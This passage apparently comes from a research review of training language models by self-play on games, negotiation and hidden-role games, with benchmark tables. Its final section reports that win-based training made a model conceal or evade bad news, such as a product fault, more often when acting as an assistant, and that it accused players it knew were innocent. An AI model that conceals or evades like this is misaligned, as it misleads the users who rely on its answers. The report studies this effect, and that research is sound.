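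This is rare evidence from a market with real goods, but there isn't much of it. The employees volunteered, knew each other, and traded mostly cheap items for a week. The price gaps come from the two markets that included both models, and nobody carried out the deals made there. The study also compared a larger model with a smaller one, rather than more reasoning with less. Every participant had an agent, so no model bargained with a person.

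### When people think the opponent is an AI

People who bargain with a model may put it at a disadvantage that other models would not. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured this disadvantage using only human players. Their 2,234 paid participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, for ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and none could see their own label. Any difference in how players treated opponents with different labels therefore came from the label, not from how a model plays.

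In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round and those labelled human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%. The difference began with the opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. The final deals included "AI" players in 84% of rounds and "human" players in 88%, but worse terms accounted for about 71% of the earnings gap. The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

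Describing the AI as a delegate for a real person made little difference. The gap was £0.16 a round when the instructions described an independent agent and £0.15 when they described a delegate, although a modest effect is still possible. Someone who sends an openly labelled agent to bargain with people might therefore get worse terms even if the agent negotiates as well as they would. Godazgar and colleagues tested only one simple game with participants in the United States, and the behaviour of real models may change people's expectations.

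Cicero played anonymously, so its results show how well it played against opponents who did not know it was an AI. It might have found fewer allies if they had known.

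## Training by self-play on games

Researchers claim that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, makes it better at the games it trains on, at games it has never played, and at mathematics and other reasoning outside games. These claims need different evidence, and the one about mathematics is the hardest to test.

### How SPIRAL works

In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, a game in which two players trade goods, such as wood and gold, that each values differently. The software picks a game and shows the model the position from the first player's seat. The model writes out its reasoning and puts a move in a box. The software makes the move, then prompts the same model to move from the second seat. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Each player's score applies to every turn that player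 took. A full run of 400 updates took about 25 hours on eight GPUs for a 4-billion-parameter model.

The negotiation is zero-sum, unlike the bicycle sale. In *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a player wins if their goods have gained more value than the opponent's by the end. Under that rule, a bicycle buyer who pays $42 would lose, because she gains $8 and the seller gains $12. Walking away would give her a draw, so she would learn to refuse a sale that benefits her. Training on realistic bargaining therefore needs a different reward.

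### A baseline for each seat

Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win from the first seat is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline *b* for each game *G* and seat *p*, and updates it after every game with result *R*:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

With α = 0.95, the baseline is a running average that gives the latest game a weight of 5%. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games, draws 10% and loses 30%. The baselines settle near +0.3 for the first seat and −0.3 for the second, which gives these advantages:

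| Result for the player | First seat | Second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Draw | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Loss | −1.3 | −0.7 |

A single baseline for both seats would stay at zero, because the two players' rewards always sum to zero. Using a separate baseline for each seat reduces the noise only modestly in this example, lowering the average squared advantage from 0.90 to 0.81. If the first player won 80% of games and lost 10%, it would fall to 0.41.

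Without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it wrote little more than "bet" in a box. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues give different timings for the collapse, placing it within 100 updates, at around 150 and after 200. They attribute the collapse to noisy updates, which fits the erratic spikes they recorded beforehand. The reward also didn't depend on the reasoning, since "bet" is a legal move with or without an argument for it. With the baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

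### Play in familiar and unfamiliar games

Liu and colleagues tested the trained model against Gemini 2.0 Flash in the three training games and three new ones. They also tested an instruction-tuned model that had not had this training. These are the win rates:

| Game | In training? | Base model | After self-play | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
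| Kuhn poker | Yes | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Simple Negotiation | Yes | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Snake | No | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| Pig Dice | No | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Truth and Deception | No | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Self-play clearly improved the base model in both groups of games. But the base model started out worse than random moves in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, so part of the gain probably comes from learning to follow the rules. The instruction-tuned model did about as well overall as the self-play model (57.6% against 59.5%) and was better at negotiation. In Pig Dice, a player keeps rolling a die to collect points and loses the turn's points on a 1. The game is mostly luck, and nobody should win 99.8% of games against a competent opponent, so Gemini was probably failing to play properly.

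None of these win rates measures how close the model's Kuhn poker play is to equilibrium. To test this, researchers could count how often it bluffs with a jack in the second seat, where the equilibrium rate is one in three. SPIRAL also trains without a drift penalty, so the model's strategy could cycle. During training, the model won 51% to 52% of games against the version from 16 updates earlier, which is consistent with either steady improvement or a cycle in which each version beats the last.

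Training against fixed opponents worked less well than self-play. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random. When it trained against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it improved and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. But the model could also have been held back against Gemini because it won none of its early games, and a model that always loses has little to learn from.

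### Gains outside games

The best-known result concerns eight benchmarks, six in mathematics, one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and one of multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro). The middle column shows a comparison in which models copied 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B:

| Model | Before | After copying games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
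| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The last model already reasoned at length, and it gained only 1.4 points. It is the most similar of these models to the leading models of 2026, so Qwen3-4B-Base's 10.5-point gain is a poor guide to how much self-play would improve them.

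Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, which was nine-tenths of the improvement from training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and very little strategy to learn, so the gain seems more likely to come from general habits, such as working through cases, than from anything specific to poker.

Liu and colleagues looked for such habits by having GPT-4.1 classify 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, and expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These counts don't measure whether the model used the methods correctly. In one of the published examples of transfer, the model averages a product over all orderings of six numbers by multiplying their separate averages. The solution is wrong because this method is valid only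 for independent draws, and numbers in a permutation are not independent.

### Could uninformative rewards do the same?

Some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. So a better mathematics score after training on tic-tac-toe doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the game.

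*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations for why training with random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maths scores. The first is clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. *Spurious Rewards* shows that clipping can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random, and one of this model's habits is reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that random rewards do less harm to a strong model, because fewer of the answers they reinforce are wrong.

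Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improve some models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that they helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama or harmed it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination as the cause because the problems it used for training don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though the model could still have seen the test problems. The effect is not unique to Qwen. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model with two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards and got different outcomes, although the versions differed only in that one had already been trained on 5 billion more tokens.

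Some of SPIRAL's results are hard to explain this way. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, but self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on that exam from 6.2% to 13.3%. Training on the same games against fixed opponents gave smaller gains, so familiarity with the games can't explain the whole improvement. Octothinker, a Llama-family model, gained 8 points, but its developers had given it extra mathematical training before any reinforcement learning. The OLMo-2 result suggests that such training can change how a model responds to random rewards.

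SPIRAL lacks the most direct control, which would be to keep the training the same but decide each winner by a coin toss. Its run against a random opponent is not equivalent, because good play still wins more often than bad play. SPIRAL's settings include clipping, so the mechanism described in *Spurious Rewards* could operate.

Answer format may also explain some of the gains, because self-play trains a model to put its answer in the box that scoring software often checks. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared base models with versions trained on mathematics, scoring the same outputs with two programs. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, 82% of the reported gain for four pairs of models disappeared under the program that also accepted answers stated in the text. For one question about running speed, a base model and its trained version both chose 5 metres per second,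 but only the trained version boxed its answer.

Lyu did not test SPIRAL. On ordinary mathematics problems, both versions of Lyu's models boxed nearly all their answers, so format explained almost none of the gain there. Liu and colleagues also gave the untrained Qwen models worked examples on the two non-mathematics benchmarks, which should have reduced the problem. Rescoring SPIRAL's saved outputs would show how much of the problem remains, without new training.

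### New ability or better use of old ability

SPIRAL's scores are average success rates, so they can't show whether self-play lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this on the Absolute Zero system, in which a model sets programming problems for itself. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem and the base models did better with many, though the base models' lead was small enough to be chance. Yue and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in ordinary reasoning training.

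The models' outputs also became less varied during training, as in other reinforcement learning. About 46% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights did not change, a smaller share than in ordinary reinforcement learning but a larger one than in training on examples. These results may not carry over to games against an opponent.

### Grading the reasoning

In SPIRAL, a win by a crude rule such as "King beats Queen" counts as much as a win by careful calculation. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of games and adjusted the advantage accordingly:

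$$A'=\varphi A+\beta\psi$$

The grade φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning would apply outside the game. The grade ψ runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the turns. Feng and colleagues set β to 0.2.

Oddly, the formula penalizes abstract reasoning more than game-specific reasoning when the model loses. In the earlier example, a loss from the first seat has *A* = −1.3. The adjusted advantage is −1.1 if the reasoning was abstract and coherent (φ = 1, ψ = 1), and 0 if it was specific to the game and did not develop (φ = 0, ψ = 0). The multiplier makes the model learn more from games with abstract reasoning, whether it won or lost, so it doesn't reward abstraction as such.

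Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, Stratagem averaged 43.3% on SPIRAL's eight benchmarks, compared with 37.5% when Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL. But SPIRAL's published average is 44.5%, so whether Stratagem improves on SPIRAL depends on which result is the right comparison. Some of the headline gains are also small in absolute terms. On the 2024 AIME, the rise from 10% to 20% is three more problems out of 30, and the score was 10% again when β was set to 0.05.

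There is less evidence on unfamiliar games. Stratagem beat Gemini 2.0 Flash more often than the rerun of SPIRAL did in Snake, Pig Dice and Truth and Deception, but each result comes from ten matches. Its lead over the rerun in Snake, 35% to 15%, is a difference of two matches.

### Generating new games

A model can run out of things to learn from a small set of games. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's games, the share of draws rose from 7% to 25%. Their system, GameSmith, therefore had GPT-5 write new games within fixed templates for board, card and trading games. A second model wrote its own program from the same rules, and the system rejected a game if the two programs ever gave different results. This added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, with 336 variants in all.

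With so many variants, a separate running average for each one is unreliable, because the model seldom returns to the same variant. GameSmith's baseline combines two estimates:

$$b_i=\frac{K\,\bar y+\kappa\,m}{K+\kappa}$$

Here *ȳ* is the average result of the *K* other games of the same variant and seat in the batch, and *m* is a prediction from the variant's rules and size, based on all earlier batches. The weight κ is 4. For example, if the other four games were three wins and a loss, *ȳ* is 0.5, and if the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. GameSmith also subtracts half of a rough estimate of the current position's value, so moves made when the player was already ahead get less credit for a win.

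Before any self-play, the models copied the reasoning of Qwen3-32B as it played the games. Li and colleagues compared this with copying the same teacher's solutions to logic, spatial and mathematics problems. The table gives averages over 13 reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Copied other problems | Copied SPIRAL's games | Copied GameSmith's games | GameSmith plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
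| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, copying accounts for 17.0 points of the 19.4-point gain and self-play for 2.4. The 2.4 points may overstate the effect of self-play, because Li and colleagues selected its result from several points in the run but measured copying only at the end. Much of the benefit of copying games also seems to come from the teacher's reasoning rather than the games, since copying its reasoning on other problems worked nearly as well for three models and clearly better for Mistral Nemo. The best result for games was in mathematics, where Qwen3-4B-Base reached 45.7% after training on the games and 40.6% after training on the other problems, even though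 43% of those problems were competition mathematics.

Li and colleagues also had models copy only the boxed moves, without the reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8% because it began answering immediately. Practice with boxes is therefore not enough, but the experiment doesn't measure how much a model gains when it reasons as before but boxes its answer more reliably.

The trained models also played against an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on 54 game variants they had not trained on. GameSmith's model won 42.5% of best-of-three series and the model trained on SPIRAL's games won 33.5%. Self-play improved both, from 39.7% and 26.7% respectively, but neither won half of its series. The comparison favours GameSmith's model, which had trained on other variants of the same games. Most of those games were entirely new to the other model.

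### Learning from a search program

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used specialist programs for self-play instead of the language model. They trained one program for each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. For each position, the program ran 50 simulations and recorded its preferred move, an alternative and likely replies. Software replayed these sequences of moves to check them and converted them into text.

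The language model then wrote its own answer to each position without seeing this record. A frozen copy of the model, which could see it, gave a probability for every possible next token, and training moved the first model's probabilities toward the copy's. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the procedure with moves from a simple rule-based program. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and win rates in board games outside the training set:

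| Model | Measure | Untrained | Rule-based program | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 24.1% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| | New games | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Mathematics | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| | New games | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| | New games | 45% | 50% | 50% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the rule-based program produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics, so expert search explains only a small part of the gain. That model's win rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 games each. If each rate does come from 20 games, the model's lead over the control in new games is two games. Qwen3-8B with thinking on got better at new games but not at mathematics.

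### One model, four starting scores

All four projects trained Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on MATH-500, but they report very different scores for the untrained model:

| Project | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | 73.4% | 78.2% | 4.8 |
| Stratagem | 65.8% | 76.0% | 10.2 |
| GameSmith, copying only | 63.2% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Search distillation | 56.4% | 74.0% | 17.6 |

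The trained scores differ by at most 6 points, while the untrained scores differ by up to 17. Search distillation has the largest gain but the lowest final score. Most of the difference between the reported gains therefore comes from how each team measured the starting point.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that low base-model scores also inflated the gains reported in other work on reinforcement learning. The prompt is one likely cause, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowers its base models' scores. Of the four gains, SPIRAL's 4.8 points are the least likely to come from a badly measured baseline, because its untrained model scored highest.

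## Training models to negotiate and to play hidden-role games

SPIRAL's trading game is zero-sum. In 2026, several research groups instead trained models on negotiations in which both sides can gain, and on hidden-role games between teams. Some of the groups also checked how the training changed what the models tell other players.

### A buyer trained on price

The buyers that Liu and colleagues tested on Amazon products, with reasoning on and off, were baselines for a buyer they trained themselves. It began as the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B and practised against a seller played by the same model. If *B* is the buyer's budget, *C* the seller's cost and *P* the agreed price, the reward for a deal is

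$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A bicycle buyer who pays $42 would earn 8/20 = 0.4. The rest of the scoring is the same as for the baselines, with 0 for no deal and −1 for an offer over budget. Breaking the message format also earns −1.

For some products, the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, so no price suits both sides. Software stops the seller from selling below its cost, *C*, so the formula gives −1 or less for any deal. The limit turns this into exactly −1, and the buyer does best by walking away. Without that check, training could have taught the buyer to exploit sellers that mistakenly agree to a loss.

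Each training step used 64 products, with eight negotiations over each, and GRPO compared the eight with one another. The run lasted 60 steps and used 802 products, none of which were among the 128 test products.

One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer earned nothing. After training, the buyer opened at $10, rose to $25 and then offered $30, saying it could go no higher. The seller accepted again, and the buyer's reward was 26/32.76, or 0.79.

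The buyer's behaviour changed in four phases:

1. **Steps 0–12.** The buyer learned to open far below its budget, and its share of the surplus rose.
2. **Steps 12–20.** It opened so low that sellers often refused to deal. The deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising because a few very good deals offset many failures.
3. **Steps 20–30.** It raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered.
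4. **Steps 30–60.** It lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of possible deals still went through.

Liu and colleagues attribute the late gains to better persuasion, but they did not test the same offers without the persuasive text, so the buyer may also have learned a better sequence of prices. In the cologne sale, at least, the buyer's wording probably mattered, because the seller's private reasoning included the buyer's $30 cap on its offer.

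The table shows average rewards against five sellers. All but the last are Qwen3-30B, with different instructions:

| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer, high effort | Trained buyer's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 | 92% |
| Begs for a higher price | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 | 77% |
| Insults the buyer | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.227 | 73% |
| Refuses nearly every offer | −0.369 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 40% |
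| GPT-5.4, high effort | −0.274 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75% |

(The main text of the study gives lower figures than its appendix for GPT-5.4 against the insulting seller, 0.126, and the refusing seller, −0.001. The table uses the appendix.)

Against the neutral seller, the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 each closed about 92% of deals. The trained buyer did better because it negotiated lower prices, getting 84% of the surplus per deal compared with GPT-5.4's 44%.

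The GPT-5.4 seller is a better test because the buyer did not train against it. After the same correction for failed negotiations, the published share of 0.408 becomes about 54% of the surplus per deal for the trained buyer, compared with 20% for GPT-5.4. The buyer had therefore learned more than the weaknesses of one seller, although its share fell by about a third.

The trained buyer got these prices, but more of its negotiations failed. A quarter of the possible deals with the GPT-5.4 seller fell through, compared with about 9% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. The reward covers only the buyer's gain, so training did not penalize the buyer for the seller's share of a lost deal.

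### Six kinds of negotiation

A model trained only to haggle over prices might not be able to negotiate deals with several terms. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a system called SocialRL to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each of six settings. They used PPO and gave one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each negotiation.

In the two price settings, the reward is the share of the price range that the model wins. In the others, the best possible result varies a lot between scenarios. When two campers both need food most, for example, neither can expect a perfect outcome. For dividing items and negotiating job terms, the researchers therefore compared the model's score *z* with a reference score *m*, taken from an efficient and reasonably fair agreement in the same scenario:

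$$r=\frac{\sigma\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A score of 0.6 gives a reward of 0.54 if the reference is 0.6, and 0.35 if the reference is 0.8. The reward rises fastest around the reference, so training mainly teaches the model to turn weak agreements into good ones.

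| Setting | What the two sides negotiate | Untrained | Trained | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.653 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood for a camping trip | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.491 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | The price of a listed item | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.540 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | Five terms of employment | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
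| Calendar | A meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.673 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | The price of a purchase | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.985 |
| Average | | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.708 |

Together, the six small specialists did about as well as GPT-4.1, a much larger model that answers directly. GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead on average, mostly because of the two price settings and Calendar.

Reinforcement learning alone did not improve the model on Craigslist, because the model rarely made low opening offers and so had no successful examples of them to learn from. Hua and colleagues trained it to copy example negotiations before reinforcement learning, and did the same for Marketplace. Liu and colleagues' larger model learned to open with low offers without examples.

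### Skills that carry over

Models trained on a single setting improved mainly in other settings with a similar structure. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on Job Interview brought small gains in four of the other five settings. Training on Calendar, which involves negotiating meeting times, lowered the Craigslist score to 0.167 and the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311.

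The researchers then built a single model for all six settings in two ways. The first method trained it on the settings one after another, with Calendar first, so that later training could repair the damage, and Craigslist just before Marketplace. This model averaged 0.627, compared with about 0.58 for a random order and 0.562 for an order designed to be bad. The final tests of these orders used just ten scenarios per setting, so the ranking might change with other scenarios. In the second method, the model wrote its own messages and was trained to match the specialists' token preferences. It reached 0.597 after only 60 updates.

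Hua and colleagues also tested whether reasoning explicitly about the counterpart helps. In four of the settings, they asked the model to write down what its counterpart wanted, choose a move, and predict the reply. Asking the untrained model to do this lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Training the model to copy only the moves in examples by GPT-5.2 raised the score to 0.500, and training it to copy both the moves and this reasoning raised it to 0.546.

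Models that predicted the next reply more accurately also negotiated better, while accuracy about the other side's preferences made little difference. This fits the car negotiations, in which sellers knew what buyers wanted but did not profit from it. However, copying the reasoning may help regardless of its subject, since in GameSmith, copying a stronger model's reasoning on unrelated problems also helped. A fair control would use equally long GPT-5.2 reasoning that does not model the other side.

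### Rewarding wins in hidden-role games

A hidden-role game ends with a clear winner, but a villager can reason well and still lose because the others vote badly. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding only the final win did not reliably teach models to play. The researchers trained one player at a time in six games, alongside models that were not being trained, with a reward of 1 if the player's side won and 0 otherwise.

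In Avalon, where a good team tries to complete missions that hidden evil players can sabotage, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but its mean over the whole run was only 0.25. In Werewolf, the reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38. In Spyfall, a game of questions about a secret location, the reward barely changed.

The exception was the Assassin in Avalon. If the good team completes its missions, the Assassin can still win for evil by identifying Merlin, the good player who knows who is evil. When the model always played this role, its results improved steadily even though its messages became shorter, as it learned to save its effort for the final guess. The result then depends heavily on one decision, which makes credit assignment much easier.

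### Rewarding correct beliefs and influence

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on parts of the game. In one task, a model read part of an Avalon game and was rewarded for how accurately it identified each player's team. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. The starting accuracy was poor, because three of the five players in a standard five-player game are good, so calling everyone good would be right 60% of the time.

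The best evidence that the model learned to use clues is that, after training, its accuracy rose from 71% after the first mission to 80% after the third. Before training, its accuracy fell from 58% to 41% between the same two points, although it had seen more evidence by then.

To train models on full games, the researchers combined several scores:

$$R=\lambda_1R_{\text{read}}+\lambda_2R_{\text{influence}}+\lambda_3R_{\text{events}}-\lambda_4P_{\text{format}}-\lambda_5P_{\text{leak}}$$

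The weights λ set the importance of each part. *R*_read scores the player's private beliefs about roles. In Werewolf, it uses F1, which penalizes both missed werewolves and false accusations. A villager who suspects three players, including both werewolves, has found every werewolf but is right about only two of the three suspects, which gives an F1 of 0.8. *R*_influence measures whether other players then vote as the speaker intended, and *R*_events rewards useful events such as exiling a werewolf. The penalties are for invalid output and for illegally revealing secret information.

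A single policy controlled every player on one side. Training raised its win rate from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained village side won 72% to 96% of its games against nine different models playing the werewolves.

The village wins Werewolf by getting rid of the werewolves, so a reward for exiling each one is close to a reward for winning, given in stages. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe the win rate as a separate test, because the reward does not include it. The full-game runs also trained a whole side, while the published win-only runs trained one player, so the large difference between their results could come from either the reward or the number of players trained.

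The researchers also report that blinded human raters scored the trained village higher, at 2.52 out of 5 versus 1.43. However, one robustness check excludes games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that model overlapped with the evaluator, which suggests that a model supplied many of the ratings.

### Wins as the only measure of success

A month later, He, Li and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Fujitsu got much better results from a reward based on winning. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, they trained Qwen3-4B in two stages. The model first learned to imitate turns from 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, then trained with GRPO on wins and losses, with a penalty for unreadable moves. The model being trained played one seat, frozen earlier versions of it played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B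 played the other side.

The training games were Werewolf, Insider and Undercover. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess, and in Undercover, two players have a different secret word from everyone else. The new games were Spyfall, Chameleon and Resistance, a relative of Avalon. In the tests, the model controlled a whole team against Gemma:

| Training | Win rate, training games | Win rate, new games |
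|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Copying winning turns | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Copying, then 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Copying, then 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Second run, 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Ten smaller runs, average after 240 updates | 75.0% | 45.8% |

Copying and reinforcement learning each account for about half of the gain on the training games. Copying barely improved results on the new games, so any gain there came from reinforcement learning.

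The 54% on new games is a best case, because He and colleagues chose the 180-update version for its results on those same games, and the second run had lost its gain by 180 updates. The ten smaller runs involved no such selection, so their average gain of 6 points is a better guide to what the method usually achieves. On a wider set of 17 social games, the trained model's rating rose by 42 Elo points, mostly because of the hidden-role games. Its results in bluffing games did not clearly change.

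Some of the tactics the model learned were crude. In one game of Werewolf, the seer said that two players were pushing the group to target Shirley, and proposed voting them out. The other villagers repeated the speech almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf. Repeating the speech was an effective way to coordinate, but a human opponent would notice it quickly.

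Further training made the model worse at new games. For example, in a game of Chameleon after 240 updates, a player that had to guess the secret word output "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed its own earlier clue.

### Why the results differ

The model trained by He and colleagues had a better start. It had already copied good play and won 57% of its training games before reinforcement learning began, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Avalon player won about 23%. Hua and colleagues' Craigslist results also suggest that examples can matter a great deal. But a shortage of wins cannot be the whole explanation, because a player who wins 23% of the time would lose all eight games in a group only about 12% of the time, so most groups would still contain both wins and losses.

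The way each team compared games may matter more. He and colleagues replayed each starting position eight times with the same roles and seats, so differences in reward came from play and luck. In Zhang and colleagues' main win-only runs, the trained player's role varied. If a group mixed roles, some of the advantage would have gone to whoever had the easier role, a problem SPIRAL's separate baselines address. But Merlin and two other Avalon roles stayed erratic even when the role was fixed, so mixed roles can't explain everything either.

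Measurement noise may also explain part of the instability. The peak and final rewards that Zhang and colleagues report for Werewolf, Secret Hitler and Spyfall all match multiples of one-eighth after rounding, which suggests that each point may average as few as eight games. If the true win rate is 50%, a measurement from eight games has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. By contrast, He and colleagues tested each version on 360 positions from the training games and 360 from new games, enough to detect a modest gain.

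Training stability also depends on which players the model controls. When He and colleagues let one policy control both teams in self-play, training collapsed after about 90 updates. On the training games, controlling one whole team worked as well as controlling a single player, but it did worse on the new games.

The studies show that a win-only reward can teach hidden-role play if the model starts with some skill and plays enough comparable games. They do not show that it works better than rewarding correct beliefs. A fair comparison would start both training runs from the same trained model, then measure the resulting models' win rates in the same seats against the same opponents.

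### Lying in games and outside them

Rewarding a model for winning a hidden-role game partly rewards it for deceiving other players. Zhang and colleagues trained models directly to deceive in One Night Werewolf, where a player called the Minion tries to protect the werewolf by getting an innocent player voted out. All five models they tested improved. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 percentage points with DeepSeek-7B but by only 4 with Qwen3-4B.

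He and colleagues measured how the lies changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the games with everyone's private information and labelled the speeches. The researchers also tested the model outside games with AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling:

| Measure | Untrained | After copying | 180 updates | 240 updates |
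|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games: accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Games: states a fact it knows is false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Assistant: truthful | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| Assistant: conceals or evades | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| Assistant: states a falsehood | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |

The game rows cover speeches by the hidden side, and the second of these rows excludes Undercover. During reinforcement learning, the model made fewer false statements that others could check and more accusations that they could not disprove. In the assistant conversations, the model likewise shifted from outright lies to evasion, but it did not become more honest. Counting only false statements would make the trained model look more honest than it is.

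Copying alone made the assistant more truthful, even though the examples came from games that involve lying. This may be because the copied turns taught it a shorter, more restrained style. Its replies became about half as long, which gave it fewer opportunities for false reassurance. GPT-6-Luna both played the human and judged these conversations, so the rates can be used to compare the four versions with one another but not with other studies.

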